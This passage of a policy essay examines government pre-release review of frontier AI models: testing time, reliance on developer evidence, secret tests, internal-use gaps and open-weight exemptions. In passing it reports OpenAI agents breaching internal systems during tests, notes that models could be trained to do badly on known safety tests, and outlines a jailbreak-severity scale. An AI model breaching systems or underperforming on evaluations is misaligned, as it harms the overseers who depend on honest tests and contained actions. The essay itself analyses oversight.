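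Longer reviews help only gradually. At the same pace, the 90 days in the earlier drafts of the order would have allowed three times as much testing as 30 days and reduced the upper limit in this example to about 33. So a review before release is much better at finding what a model readily does than at ruling out what determined people can make it do.

Anthropic accepted this limit and planned to find some problems after the launch. It kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and is setting up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. A developer can improve a model's safeguards at any time if the model runs on the developer's own servers.

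Commercial pressure also shortens reviews. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* points out that every week of the limited preview gave OpenAI's rivals another week to court its business customers. When Fable 5 disappeared, automated work stopped halfway through, and companies rushed to replace it with other models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Officials who know this may hesitate to ask for two more weeks of review. There is no evidence that they approved either model too early, but almost all the pressure is to approve quickly, because people whom a hasty release might harm don't yet know they have anything to complain about.

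### Evidence from the developer

Government reviewers depend heavily on the company whose model they are judging. Anthropic has promised them early access to its models and safeguards, a large amount of computing power, tests and tools, and technical staff to work beside them. Agencies probably couldn't do the work well without this help, because the company knows the model best and a leading model is expensive to run.

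Reviewers may look mostly at the dangers the company has chosen to test for. A developer that has worked hard on cyberattacks will have excellent tests for them, but may have none for a danger it hasn't thought of. The most valuable part of Anthropic's commitment is that it allows the government to run its own evaluations. The agencies should decide which tests to run before they see the company's results, for the same reason that a physician does better to choose a treatment before seeing an AI program's recommendation.

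Evidence from third parties matters too. The report that led to Fable 5 being taken down came from Amazon, which supplies most of Anthropic's cloud computing. Before the launch, Anthropic and the official testers had either not raised the problem or considered it too minor to matter.

Developers are also helping to write the standard by which officials may judge them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, with four criteria:

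- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Such a scale would have been useful in June, when the company and the government disagreed about how serious the Amazon report was. The technique would score low on the first criterion, according to Anthropic's tests. But that criterion favours developers as a group, because the score falls whenever any of them releases a more capable model. An agency could reduce this effect by measuring the gain against what was available on a fixed date.

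### Classified tests

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and attackers could use a published list of dangerous abilities to decide which ones to look for.

But secrecy also hides how carefully officials work. Newsgroup readers could see every approved article, whereas the public sees only that officials cleared a model. The public record would look the same whether officials tested every model thoroughly or approved each one after a glance.

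A coalition of more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. The main complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) is that selected technology companies had seen the framework while smaller and open-source developers mostly had not. The request is modest, because publishing the procedure would show who reviews a model, how long they have, and how a developer can answer objections, without disclosing any test questions. The agencies could also publish how many models they examined and how often a developer changed something as a result.

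Secrecy also complicates work with other governments. The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Conner says it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the institute counted as one of the framework's "trusted partners", US agencies would test first and the British testers would have only the time left before launch. That would waste a useful second opinion. Two teams that each miss half of the serious problems would together miss only a quarter if their mistakes were unrelated, though teams that rely on the same company's evidence will often miss the same things.

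### Harm before release

Unlike an article waiting in a moderator's mailbox, an unreleased model can cause harm, because its developer may already be using it to write software, run experiments or test computer security. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists a breach of internal systems by OpenAI's agents among the behaviour that had surfaced in recent tests. Checking a model just before release comes too late to prevent that kind of harm.

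The federal review poorly covers models that a company uses internally but doesn't release. A developer may ask the government about a model that is still in development, but the 30 days of access are tied to a planned release. If a company decided that its strongest model was too dangerous to sell and kept it for its own engineers, there would be no release date to count back from.

Keeping the model inside the company would protect the public from customers who might misuse it. It wouldn't help if the model broke into other systems, an employee misused it, or somebody stole it. A stricter release gate might even encourage companies to keep more models to themselves, since they could still use them for research without outside review.

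Approval would therefore have to start earlier, for example before a company gives a new model access to its code or lets it run unsupervised overnight. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during the development of Critical models, but OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached that level.

### Weights that anyone can copy

The Fable 5 case also shows how much control a developer keeps over a model on its own servers. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. and withdrew the model the same day. Usenet's cancel messages were a far less reliable way to withdraw a post.

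A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of such a model to allow more safety tests. *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) quotes OpenAI's head of research, Aidan Clark, as explaining, "This one can't be deprecated." A mistake with such a model is permanent, so careful review before release is more valuable than it is for Fable 5.

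Three people familiar with the White House plan for vetting AI models told reporters that it would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). One argument for the exemption is that these models are less capable than the best American ones. Another is that a Chinese company has little reason to submit its model to the NSA, because it can publish the weights from abroad, much as anyone with a willing neighbouring site could start an alt.* group without asking the backbone administrators.

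This weakens the case for the federal review but does not defeat it. If open-weight models take nine months to match a model under review, banks and hospitals with early access to that model have at least nine months to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The review then serves more as an early warning than as a barrier. The extra time helps only if they use it, and it would shrink if open models caught up faster. An exemption based on those models' weakness would then need to end.

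### California's disclosure law

California regulates what AI companies disclose instead of approving their models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, while public bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

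The law doesn't require a company to get anyone's approval before releasing a model. It does cover some risks that approval before release would miss, because large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Singer and colleagues think the law's main benefit is producing evidence for later policy. They think the state still needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that it learns enough about serious incidents.

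Disclosure can't stop a dangerous release in time, but it can make a rubber stamp easier to detect. If a company publishes its reasons for thinking a model safe and a serious incident follows, others can go back and see where the reasoning failed. Under a secret review, even the fact that officials had doubts might never come out. The two approaches would work better together than either does alone. (Some of the people behind *Trust but Verify* have since joined AI companies, including one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who is now at Anthropic.)

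### Licensing by another name

The Congressional Research Service says the federal review could give agencies time to find vulnerabilities and ways of abusing a model before its release. It also warns that the review could leave gaps if important developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short.

Critics on the other side think the scheme is already more than voluntary. The full title of Conner's article calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Some evidence supports this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) describes a similar approval for OpenAI. A developer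 may well cooperate after just seeing the government shut down a competitor. But both cases came before the framework was finished, and two cases from one summer can't show how it works now.

The objection that secret rules favour large companies is right about access to the rules. It is less clear who would be most burdened by the review itself. If the reported exemption holds, many smaller developers with open-weight models won't face a review, and the delays will fall mainly on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. A small company with a very capable closed model would be worst off, because it might have to meet a standard it had never seen.

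Delaying a model can also do harm. Three days after the directive against Anthropic, a group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift it, arguing that it might help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). OpenAI similarly objected that the process for GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems. Giving selected defenders early access answers part of this criticism, but everyone else still has to wait.

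Both companies still want formal rules. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. One bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require certain models to be evaluated before release.

Giving the agency the power to refuse a release would remove the most obvious weakness of the June order, which is that a developer can ignore a serious finding. It would also make the agency's mistakes more serious. An author rejected by one moderator could post in another newsgroup, but a developer refused by the agency would have no other agency in the country to apply to. A law granting this power would need to require the agency to give its reasons and let the developer appeal to somebody outside it.

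The law would also have to specify what happens when reviewers miss a deadline. If no decision counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let models through without examining them. If it counts as refusal, the agency can block releases without reaching a decision, just as absent moderators blocked posts for years. A fixed deadline with one extension, which the agency would have to justify publicly, would reduce both risks.
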